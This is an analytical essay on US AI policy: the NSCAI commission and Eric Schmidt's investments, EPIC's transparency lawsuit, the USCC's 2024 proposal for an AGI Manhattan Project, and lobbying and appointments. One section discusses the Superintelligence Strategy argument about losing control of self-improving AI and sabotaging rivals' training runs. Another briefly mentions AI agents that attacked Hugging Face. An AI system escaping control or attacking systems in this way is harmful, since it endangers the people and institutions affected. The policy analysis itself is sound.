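Most of the research money would have gone first to universities and government laboratories, but AI research needs a lot of computing, and researchers rent much of it from the four cloud companies. Schmidt and Work wrote that they feared only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest breakthroughs. Public computing would help prevent that by supporting smaller competitors, although the big companies would probably earn money from supplying it.

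At least three members of the commission's working group on leadership in AI research, Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz, had ties to Google or Microsoft. They are listed in an internal memo from the summer of 2019 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained and released (EPIC, 2021). They also knew more about AI research than almost anyone else in Washington, which was presumably why they were in the group.

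The likely gains were small for companies of this size. Alphabet's revenue was about $258 billion in 2021, so an extra $1 billion a year in government cloud business would have added about 0.4 percent to its revenue. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon had much more to gain.

### How much became law

Critics say Congress made more than 100 of the commission's recommendations law in 2021, but other accounts of its record are vaguer or narrower. In September 2021 the commission said on Twitter that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills--some already law". With Honor, an advocacy group for veterans in politics, listed seven of the commission's priorities in the defence act for fiscal 2022, but it was counting only provisions the group had worked on, so that is not a full tally.

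Many of the changes were organisational. The defence act for fiscal 2021 made the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the defence secretary, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Congress also gave the commission more continuing attention than most advisory bodies get. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, another law required the defence secretary to report each year on the commission's recommendations and to justify any decision not to carry one out.

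Congress was much less generous with research money. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts civilian AI research funding at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of what the commission had wanted by then. If the technology companies designed the commission to get research money from Congress, the plan did not work very well.

Chip factories were the big exception. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* found that Schmidt and people acting for him played a major part in shaping the law, and that his investments could benefit from it. But Congress had its own strong reasons to act. Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips, and a chip shortage in 2021 had stopped production at American car factories.

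### Schmidt's investments

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. Most came from venture capital firms that he or his family foundation had helped finance, so he may not have chosen those companies himself. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules, and a person close to him said he had followed them.

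*Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022), an analysis written for EPIC, lists several of Schmidt's interests, including a fifth of D. E. Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund. Not everything on the list was a conflict at the time, since SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company, did not separate from Alphabet until 2022, after the commission had closed. The most troubling item is Rebellion Defense, a start-up founded in 2019 to sell AI to the military, in which Schmidt was an early and substantial investor. The commission he chaired then told the Pentagon to buy AI faster and use more commercial technology, which would help such a company directly.

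Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, when such forms usually run to no more than a dozen pages, according to EPIC (2021). The government withheld all of it when EPIC requested a copy. Confidential filing is normal for part-time advisers, so the secrecy does not suggest that Schmidt did anything improper. But it means outsiders cannot tell which investments he listed or whether he stayed out of any discussions.

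A chairman could comply fully with the federal conflict-of-interest law and still recommend policies that made his own shares more valuable. The law mainly covers matters that affect particular companies or a small, identifiable group of them. Broad advice, such as doubling the budget for AI research, usually falls outside it.

Schmidt's financial interest is clear, but its effect on the recommendations is much harder to establish. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016, before Rebellion Defense existed, and was already advising the military to adopt AI. In an August 2019 email that EPIC (2021) later obtained, he sent colleagues comments on a draft of the commission's beliefs. The comments began with a friend's observation that the West showed "increasingly societal reluctance" to deploy advanced computing, while people in China seemed to welcome it. So he was worrying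 about China in internal emails as well as in speeches.

### EPIC's lawsuit

The commission did much of its early work in secret. In its first year it held dozens of meetings, including five of the full commission, and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC says none of the meetings were open to the public. EPIC began requesting records and access in February 2019, and sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department that September.

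Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC's request for an immediate order in October, but ruled in December that the commission was a federal agency and had to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission then argued that it could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings and open them to the public. In June 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) rejected that argument. McFadden reasoned that the commission could obey both laws, because the first required it to release past records on request and the second required it to publish new ones as it created them.

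EPIC won on the main legal points. The commission held its later meetings in public, handed over fourteen batches of records by February 2021 and approved its final report after a series of public sessions. The two sides settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021).

That March, Schmidt, Work and two other members of the commission had told Congress that they had "operated in a transparent manner" over the past two years. Their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) does not mention that for much of that time the public could attend its meetings only because a court had ordered it. The commission had sent Congress its interim report, which already centred on China, in November 2019, before any outsider could watch its members deliberate.

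The released records contain some material that embarrassed the commission. One internal report about China called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI, although it also described the results as draconian. An outside group's presentation framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. EPIC had every reason to publicise a document in which a member steered a recommendation towards his or her own company, but it does not describe one. Some doubt remains because the records are redacted, and because executives whose companies all sell cloud computing could promote that shared interest without putting it in writing.

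EPIC's criticism of the final report is more persuasive than any suggestion of a plot. The commission proposed risk assessments for the government's AI systems, an independent auditor and a task force to recommend legal restrictions, which might have burdened companies that sell AI to the government. EPIC had urged the commission to propose specific limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact, but it proposed none.

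### Schmidt's contacts with China's AI industry

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, obtained emails that complicate the usual picture of Schmidt as a China hawk. In September 2019 an employee of his private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the commission's government staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The commission's research director was happy to help, according to the group's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024). Members of such bodies may not use government staff for personal purposes, so the request raises an ethics question. The emails do not show whom the staff suggested.

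Schmidt was in China from 19 to 24 November, two weeks after the commission warned Congress about Chinese AI in its interim report. He had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in Chinese AI companies, and spoke at an event with Neil Shen, another prominent investor. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a summary published by Tsinghua University, he told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and let it develop AI.

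In the same year, Schmidt's foundation put almost $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. NSCAI's final report later called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when describing the competition the West faced. The group's article presents all this as hypocrisy, and Schmidt's spokespeople did not give the group an explanation.

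The group grew out of a campaign against Google that Oracle helped to fund, but here it relied on emails and tax filings that others can check. Those documents give little support to the theory that Schmidt wanted to prolong the rivalry. Someone who owns part of China's AI industry and wants access to its leaders stands to gain from better relations. However, the sum was small beside a fortune of more than $10 billion, and Schmidt had reason to be polite as a guest in Beijing. His comments to Fu were also close to the commission's advice to Congress. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the final report urged Washington to compete head-on with China but not to cut off all joint research and technology trade.

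### Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and talks with rivals

If the members had wanted to keep the rivalry going at any cost, they would probably have rejected every agreement with China. They did reject the most ambitious one, a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the final report, opposes the ban for three reasons.

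Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might accidentally forbid weapons that the United States already used. No country could prove that a weapon was not autonomous without letting foreign inspectors read the weapon's code at short notice, which few countries would allow. The commission also expected Russia and China to make promises they would not keep, while the United States and its allies kept theirs.

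The second reason is the strongest, since a software update could let the same machine operate without a human's approval. The evidence for the third is thin. The commission argued that Russia and China probably lacked proper procedures for testing such weapons and using them lawfully, mainly on the grounds that they had not published any. It also cited a Chinese manufacturer's claim that its drone could carry out autonomous strikes, but an advertisement is poor evidence of what the Chinese military would do under a treaty.

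Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the report "shocking and frightening" in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* interpreted the commission's position as ruling out any binding prohibition on deploying autonomous weapons. That slightly overstates the position, because the chapter leaves open later rules on specific types of weapon once compliance can be verified. The commission wanted the Pentagon and the Energy Department to work on verification. For example, a weapon might keep a tamper-proof record of its operations, which inspectors could examine if they suspected cheating.

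The commission was much more willing to limit AI in nuclear forces. It asked Washington to declare publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review committed to human control, and Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in 2024. Before 2021, Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make such a promise, so China's agreement looked difficult to get when the commission called for it.

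The commission admitted that nobody could verify the nuclear pledge either, but argued that it would still help, because a country that trusts others not to automate their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. Demanding verification for autonomous weapons but not for the pledge is defensible, though it seems inconsistent. China could gain an advantage in battle by secretly breaking a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would run a terrible risk itself if it secretly let a computer launch its missiles. The pledge also required no change in American policy, which already required human control.

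The chapter is very favourable to talks. The commission noted that China had resisted a regular security dialogue for nearly a decade but had recently shown more interest in discussing military AI, and urged the State and Defense departments to take advantage of this. The United States, China and Russia could then agree on rules for how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions. The commission even suggested sharing technology with Russia and China to stop unauthorised people from using autonomous weapons, as the United States had done with locks for nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

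The commission supported something close to an incident channel, wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment without a complete break in trade, and opposed a broad limit on autonomous weapons until someone could verify compliance. The last position would be hard to reconcile with the wider version of the 2026 Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, because the commission thought it neither realistic nor desirable for a person to approve every step of an attack.

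Company interests do not explain this pattern very well. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, so a ban would have affected it little, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mostly sold the military general-purpose computing. The United States had also already opposed a ban under presidents of both parties. Work, the former Pentagon official, made the argument for autonomous weapons at a public meeting in January 2021, saying there was a "moral imperative" to find out whether they would make fewer mistakes than people.

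The chapter is weaker evidence of what limits the members would accept on their own businesses, because it deals with weapons and nuclear forces. In 2021 hardly anyone in Washington was discussing a treaty to slow the development of civilian AI, and the executives never had to vote on restricting the main products of Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

When NSCAI's legal mandate ran out in October 2021, at least a dozen of its staff moved to its private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP is a programme of a foundation that Schmidt and his wife control. Henry Kissinger helped inspire it, and its name recalls a Rockefeller project he directed in the 1950s. Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's co-founder, said Schmidt and Kissinger liked that model for its "focus on a competitor".

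SCSP is freer than NSCAI was because a private body does not have to open its meetings or release its emails. It also has more reason to want the competition to continue. Congress gave NSCAI a closing date, but SCSP exists to help the United States compete and would need a new purpose if the rivalry faded. However, its main funder is rich enough to keep it going whatever happens, so it does not need to alarm people to raise money.

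SCSP also brings industry and government together. It runs an AI expo in Washington, which Fortune (2025) described as an expression of Schmidt's view that AI, business, geopolitics and national defence are all connected. On domestic regulation, SCSP began close to the position that critics say the industry holds. Winters cites an early blog post that attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO", or fear of missing out, and "virtue signaling". Schmidt said in December 2021 that the country should wait until something bad happened before regulating, because China was not slowing down. He opposed the six-month pause proposed in 2023, saying it would "simply benefit China".

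SCSP's position on the talks that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 is less clear. The people behind it have distinguished between slowing AI development and talking to China about it. In October 2023, a few months after Schmidt rejected the pause, Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison urged the United States and China in *Foreign Affairs* to start discussing how to limit AI's dangers. In 2025, Schmidt co-wrote a strategy paper that opposed a crash programme to build AGI. Given this record, SCSP would probably welcome a US–China channel for AI incidents but resist a general slowdown, much as NSCAI would have.

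Schmidt's interests have changed since he chaired the commission. He now leads Swift Beat, a company that agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with large numbers of AI-guided drones, many for shooting down Russian drones. Better relations with China would not reduce Ukraine's need for them, but a verified limit on autonomous weapons might stop Swift Beat from selling some of its products. If Schmidt or SCSP advises Washington on such a limit, he will have a more direct stake in the decision than he or most of the other commissioners had in 2021.

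## The 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the industry figures who opposed it

In November 2024 USCC, the standing commission on China, asked Congress for a government programme to build AGI before China could, which NSCAI had never proposed. Four months later Eric Schmidt, NSCAI's former chairman, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, opposed the idea. This is contrary to the expectation that executives stoke the rivalry and public servants restrain it.

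### Who would have been paid

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this recommendation, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others" and tell the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating.

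Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a contractor cannot be sure of next year's money. A multiyear contract would make it easier to borrow for a data centre that takes years to pay for itself. The recommendation did not include a funding amount.

DX is the higher of two ratings that the Pentagon can put on an order, and a supplier must fill a DX order before any other. The rating is for programmes with "the highest national priority", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The Navy's new nuclear missile submarines have it. With a DX rating, the AGI programme would be first in line for Nvidia's chips if the company could not make enough for everyone.

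The contracts would mostly have gone to labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to the big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia and the makers of turbines and transformers would have gained indirectly. Palantir and Scale AI might have qualified as "others", but neither trains frontier models or runs large data centres. A lab the government left out could have lost badly, because its chip orders would have had to wait behind its competitors'.

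One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", adding that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors at cost plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. USCC, by contrast, proposed no limit on profits and did not settle who would own an AGI, although Kuiken told Axios he would "rather have the United States government with this capability".

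### Helberg, Kuiken and the other commissioners

The commissioner with the most obvious interest was Jacob Helberg, who advised Congress on China while working as a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. He held both roles when he told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Trump chose him the next month for a senior economic post at the State Department, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. There he launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that wants to depend less on China for chips, minerals and computing.

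However, the AGI programme does not seem to have been Helberg's idea. Kuiken told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table". According to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken had worked in Congress for two decades, including as national security adviser to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who appointed him to the commission. Helberg may have helped to persuade the other members, but nobody has published a record of their discussions, and all twelve members voted for the report.

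The commission's research on AI drew on USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), a hearing held in February 2024. Helberg chaired it with Michael Wessel, who has long advised trade unions. In his opening statement, Helberg called AI "a factory for intelligence" and said that parity with China "means the West is losing". He talked about TikTok at some length but did not mention AGI. Kuiken had not yet joined the commission.

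None of the nine witnesses worked for a frontier lab, a cloud company or a chipmaker. Five were researchers at think tanks and similar institutions, including two from RAND and two from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two came from smaller technology companies: Feroot Security, which checks websites for data leaks, and Govini, which sells the Pentagon software for analysing supply chains. These companies could profit from worries about China, though they would not build AGI themselves.

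Lobbyists could still have reached the commissioners in private. Shortly before the report came out, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington audience that the United States faced a "compute gap". His warning probably came too late to influence the report, which the commission described as current to 11 October. But OpenAI had been making similar arguments for years.

Helberg appears to have been the only one of USCC's twelve commissioners who worked for a prominent AI company. Most of the others had been congressional aides or government officials. Aaron Friedberg was a Princeton professor, and Leland Miller ran a company that sells data on the Chinese economy. "Industry-heavy" is a fair description of NSCAI, where five of the fifteen members came from large technology companies, but not of USCC.

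The recommendation that most closely matched a commissioner's job was about import duties, not AI. Kimberly Glas led the American textile makers' trade association, which had campaigned to end the duty exemption for cheap foreign parcels. USCC's second recommendation was to end that exemption for goods sold through online marketplaces.

USCC's mandate probably explains its call for an AGI Manhattan Project better than its members' jobs do. Congress created it to report on how trade with China affects national security, so its members and staff spend their time looking for dangers from China. Congress did not ask them to assess whether a race to AGI would leave the United States safer than an agreement would.

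### The evidence that China was racing

On the day the report appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched its 793 pages for evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found that the report referred to "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed, and described OpenAI as "a closed model". These basic mistakes do not refute the recommendation, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text.

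Lovely also noticed a problem with the commission's definition of AGI. It required AI "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every domain, but added that AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched ordinary professionals at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

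The commission's own findings gave little reason for an emergency. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, concluded that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and cloud services, and had an advantage in advanced chips, while China was having "mixed success". Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, also contradicted Helberg's claim, telling a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. This fits China's own AI plans, which emphasise spreading AI through the economy.

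Lovely's case also has a weakness, because he relied partly on a Chinese government plan from 2017, which reveals little about what officials privately wanted seven years later. Some Chinese companies were pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in interviews before the report came out that DeepSeek was pursuing it, and Alibaba made it its main objective in early 2025. USCC could have made a stronger case by citing such companies, but that would have been evidence of a commercial race much like the one among American labs, rather than of a state project that Washington had to match.

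Kuiken did not answer Lovely directly, but he defended acting without proof. He told Axios that he had urged the other commissioners to assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. DeepSeek's success two weeks before the interview gave his argument some support. But this reasoning would justify a race whatever the evidence showed, since a lack of evidence would only mean that the surprise had not come yet.

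The interviewer also asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", and that there were risks the country would have to confront. He did not address whether any government could control AGI, which was the question. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency.

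At the hearing to release the report, Kuiken had warned that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China built AGI first, according to The Washington Times (2024). If Chinese officials believed the same about America, an American crash programme could have prompted the Chinese programme it was meant to beat.

### What Congress and the White House did

Congress told the Pentagon in the defence act for fiscal 2026 to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, but did not create the programme.

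Private investment meant that the labs could race without the federal funding in the proposal. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced two months after the USCC's report, could cost up to $500 billion.

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he said called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' computers and data so that scientists can use AI to make discoveries faster. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part, but the order does not set a race to AGI as its aim or give AI companies a DX rating.

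The textile makers did better. Trump ended the duty-free exemption for Chinese parcels in May 2025 and for parcels from other countries in August. But he was raising tariffs on almost everything at the time, so USCC can't take much of the credit.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

By November 2025, USCC's new first priority was a single agency to run export controls, sanctions and similar measures, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Miller told ChinaTalk that the existing system sets export controls up to fail because the commerce secretary must also promote American business abroad. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commission also wanted a large national programme for quantum technology and mentioned AI alongside it.

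In the same interview, Miller said that the staff often tell commissioners the evidence does not support a claim. It is hard to see how the AGI recommendation got past the staff. *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper from March 2026, described a different kind of competition. Open models need less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. The paper concluded that even successful controls on computing power for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. The paper still warns about China, but its account is closer to Chan's than to Helberg's.

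In July 2026 a delegation from the commission visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou and discussed AI, among other subjects, with Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses. Kuiken, by then the vice chair, said the commission wanted to return at least once a year, according to *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026). Talking to Chinese officials does not commit anyone to an agreement, but it would give the commission better evidence than it had in 2024.

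USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the report's main AI proposals. Companies selling advanced chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security review and a time-limited permit before anyone could use them in critical infrastructure, national security work or systems holding sensitive personal data.

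The proposals of these three years would have helped different companies.

| Report | Proposal | Companies likely to gain | Companies likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A programme to race to AGI | Chosen labs, cloud companies and their suppliers | Labs left out of the programme |
| 2025 | One agency for export controls and sanctions | Labs that compete with Chinese ones | Nvidia and other exporters |
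| 2026 | Proof that chip sales to China do not cause shortages at home | American labs and cloud companies waiting for chips | Nvidia |
| 2026 | Security reviews of Chinese open-weight models | American model developers | American companies that build on Chinese models |

American labs benefit in every row, but this doesn't show that USCC is their ally, because a commission that wanted the United States to beat China in AI would favour them anyway. USCC was also willing to hurt Nvidia, which is worth more than any of them. The later proposals would make a trade opening harder without affecting an incident channel. The 2024 programme would have conflicted most directly with verified limits, because the government would have paid companies to go as fast as they could.

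### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Wang in March 2025. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that a Manhattan Project to build it would provoke an attack.

They argue that once AI can do AI research without human help, progress could become very fast. The leading country might then find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the system, with disastrous results for everyone. A rival would therefore be in mortal danger whether the project succeeded or failed.

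The rival would therefore not just wait. In the paper's words, a Manhattan Project assumes that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide rather than move to prevent it". They would also have the means to prevent it. The original project hid its work in remote towns, but a race to superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that depend on outside power. A rival could use spies to follow the work, hackers to sabotage a model's training and, as a last resort, missiles to destroy the buildings.

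Knowing this, each government would hold back from trying to dominate the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the United States and China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for the United States to build more of its own chips and drones and to use AI widely in its armed forces, while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. It doesn't propose to end the rivalry with China. Wang could therefore sign it only weeks after telling Trump to win the "AI War", because he was objecting to a bid for permanent dominance and not to competition.

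### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. A government that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, based on its best guess about what a rival's computers were doing. That is a much harder decision, and governments have backed away from similar ones. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and raised the idea with Moscow. They decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

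The events of 2026 also cast doubt on the claim that the standoff already exists. By September Amodei was writing that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, which is close to the danger sign the paper describes. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's labs in response. They may have issued private warnings or carried out secret attacks, but a threat the other side has not heard cannot deter it. China responded publicly by criticising American chip controls and agreeing to an incident channel.

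A country could also respond to the threat by hiding its project, spreading it over many sites or putting it underground, which would make both sabotage and any later inspection harder.

### Negotiated limits or a new interest in threats

The paper leaves room for negotiation, and its logic arguably requires it. A threat of sabotage works only if each side knows what would trigger it, so the two governments would have to tell each other which projects they considered intolerable. They would also need a way to show that an ordinary data centre was not part of such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections in which AI systems check for forbidden work and report the result without revealing other secrets. If both sides trusted such inspections, they would have most of what they need for a verified limit.

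A channel between the US and China for discussing AI incidents would also become more important. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese lab, American officials might have thought the attack was sabotage and retaliated. A quick explanation from the Chinese government could have prevented retaliation, if American officials believed it.

But governments that depend on sabotage must keep preparing for it. Each would need new ways into the other's data centres as old ones stopped working, as well as satellites and spies to watch construction. Companies that sold these services would have a reason to want the threat to last, as arms makers did in the Cold War. The preparations could also get in the way of an agreement. An inspector's list of Chinese data centres would double as a list of targets, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse access while Washington kept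 plans to destroy the sites.

On balance, the argument supports a narrow limit that rules out a sudden bid for superintelligence but permits nearly everything else. It offers much less support for a treaty on military AI, because those who make the argument want the United States to keep building such systems.

### What the three authors stood to gain

Wang and Schmidt both argued against a programme that would have enriched companies in which they had an interest. Wang's company, Scale AI, sold training data to the labs that a Manhattan Project would have paid, so it would probably have received some of the money. Schmidt owned a large stake in Google's parent company and had invested in Anthropic. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that people who profit from the US–China rivalry want as much of it as possible.

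Their interests did not all align, though. A government-led project might have put the best models under official control, and start-ups that Schmidt had backed might have had to wait for chips. The paper's advice on drones would help his drone business. In the week it came out, Scale announced its Thunderforge contract with the Pentagon. Hendrycks had less to gain. He advised Scale and Elon Musk's xAI for a one-dollar salary from each, and had campaigned for AI regulation that most of the industry opposed.

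Schmidt continued to make a similar case. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI, while China was focused on applying existing AI.

Wang's next move is harder to reconcile with the paper. After leaving Scale, he ran a division of Meta that Mark Zuckerberg named Meta Superintelligence Labs. This doesn't strictly contradict his position, because he had opposed a government's attempt to monopolise superintelligence, and Meta is a private company with several competitors. But a Chinese official watching Meta build data centres might not see much difference, and by the paper's reasoning that official would be deciding whether to sabotage them.

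## Whether lobbying, campaign money and appointments decide policy

Congress did not fund the race to AGI that USCC proposed, although AI companies would have received most of the money. But the companies can make their case without a commission, because they employ lobbyists, their owners fund election campaigns, and several of their former executives hold government posts. It is harder to show that any of this changes decisions. The best evidence comes from cases where a company and the government wanted different things.

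### Lobbying and donations

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists measured how much nine prominent AI firms spent to influence Pentagon policy. It chose companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had, so Meta could qualify through its share of Scale AI. The firms' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the firms and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent.

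This method may make lobbying look more effective than it is, because a firm that lobbied just as hard and won nothing would not be among the nine. Part of the growth also reflects how young the industry is. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so neither could have lobbied ten years ago. Americans also usually donate more to politicians in presidential election years, such as 2024, than in midterm years, such as 2022.

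The five largest contractors, Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, together receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. According to the Bulletin, they spend hundreds of millions of dollars, while the AI firms spend millions. The contractors' figure probably covers several years or includes more than lobbying, because their quarterly lobbying amounts are much smaller. In the last quarter of 2023, RTX spent $2.7 million on lobbying and Northrop Grumman $2.1 million, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation*. Palantir spent more than Northrop Grumman that quarter, nearly $2.6 million, but this was unusually high for Palantir, which spent about $5.8 million in all of 2024, up from just over $1 million in 2016.

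Venture capital firms started lobbying later. General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital first registered lobbyists in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz hired three lobbying firms in the months after Trump's election that year, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington*. The founder of a defence start-up said that Silicon Valley was copying the big contractors and that "it's all marketing."

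All these sums are small beside what the firms hope to win. If the $7.7 million is for a single year, it comes to about 13 cents for every $100 that the Pentagon earmarked for the nine firms. In a 2003 article, Stephen Ansolabehere and two other political scientists asked why companies give so little to campaigns when the government has so much to hand out. They concluded that donations buy very little, since companies would otherwise give far more. This argument is weaker for lobbying, because lobbyists mainly sell access and information, and a well-timed meeting can cost little.

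### People who move between firms and government

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used to be an executive at Scale AI. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before Scale hired him, so he did not learn his views on AI policy there. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. The Army signed its agreement with Anduril for up to $20 billion while he was in office. The agreement mostly merged existing purchasing arrangements, and federal ethics rules normally keep officials out of decisions about a recent employer for at least a year. It is not publicly known what part, if any, he played in the agreement.

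The case of the venture capitalist David Sacks is better documented. He is no longer Trump's AI adviser but still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to the Bulletin, he changed an executive order on testing new models before endorsing it. The version Trump signed in early June asked companies to let the government review their models for up to 30 days before release, but companies could refuse. The White House had earlier considered something stronger. Sacks, who invests in defence technology, therefore helped weaken a safety policy, but he has opposed heavy regulation of AI so consistently that he might have done the same without any investments.

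Mike Gallagher moved the other way, from Congress to Palantir, which has hired many former officials. One of them, Matthew Turpin, was the China director on Trump's first National Security Council. He became an adviser to Palantir in 2019 and has since argued repeatedly that the United States is in a cold war with China. The Tech Transparency Project points out that such warnings help Palantir sell software. But Gallagher and Turpin worked on the threat from China before Palantir paid them, so the company was probably choosing people who already agreed with it. It would be more troubling if officials still in government soften their treatment of a company that might employ them later, which is possible.

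Some people have moved back and forth between the Pentagon and its suppliers. Joseph Larson went from Palantir to the Pentagon's Maven project, then to Anduril, back to the Pentagon as head of Maven, and in 2024 back to Anduril. Both companies won work on Maven. The government and the companies wanted Larson because he was one of the few people who knew both the technology and the Pentagon's needs. With so few such people, the Pentagon has trouble finding an expert on military AI who has no connection to a supplier.

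In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon appointed fifteen people to its Defense Policy Board, which advises the defence secretary on strategy. They include Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, the defence investor Blake Masters and Theo Wold of Palantir. An agreement to limit military AI would be a natural subject for the board. Richard Perle resigned as its chairman in 2003 after critics objected that his business dealings created conflicts of interest, though he stayed on as a member.

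Other connections do not involve a government job. Reflection AI, one of the eight companies that agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, has received money from 1789 Capital. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner there and led the deal.

The Trump administration proposed an incident channel to China and agreed to set one up, even with all these people in or near the government. They either did not object or did not get their way.

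### The campaign groups and China

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's campaigning in 2026. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

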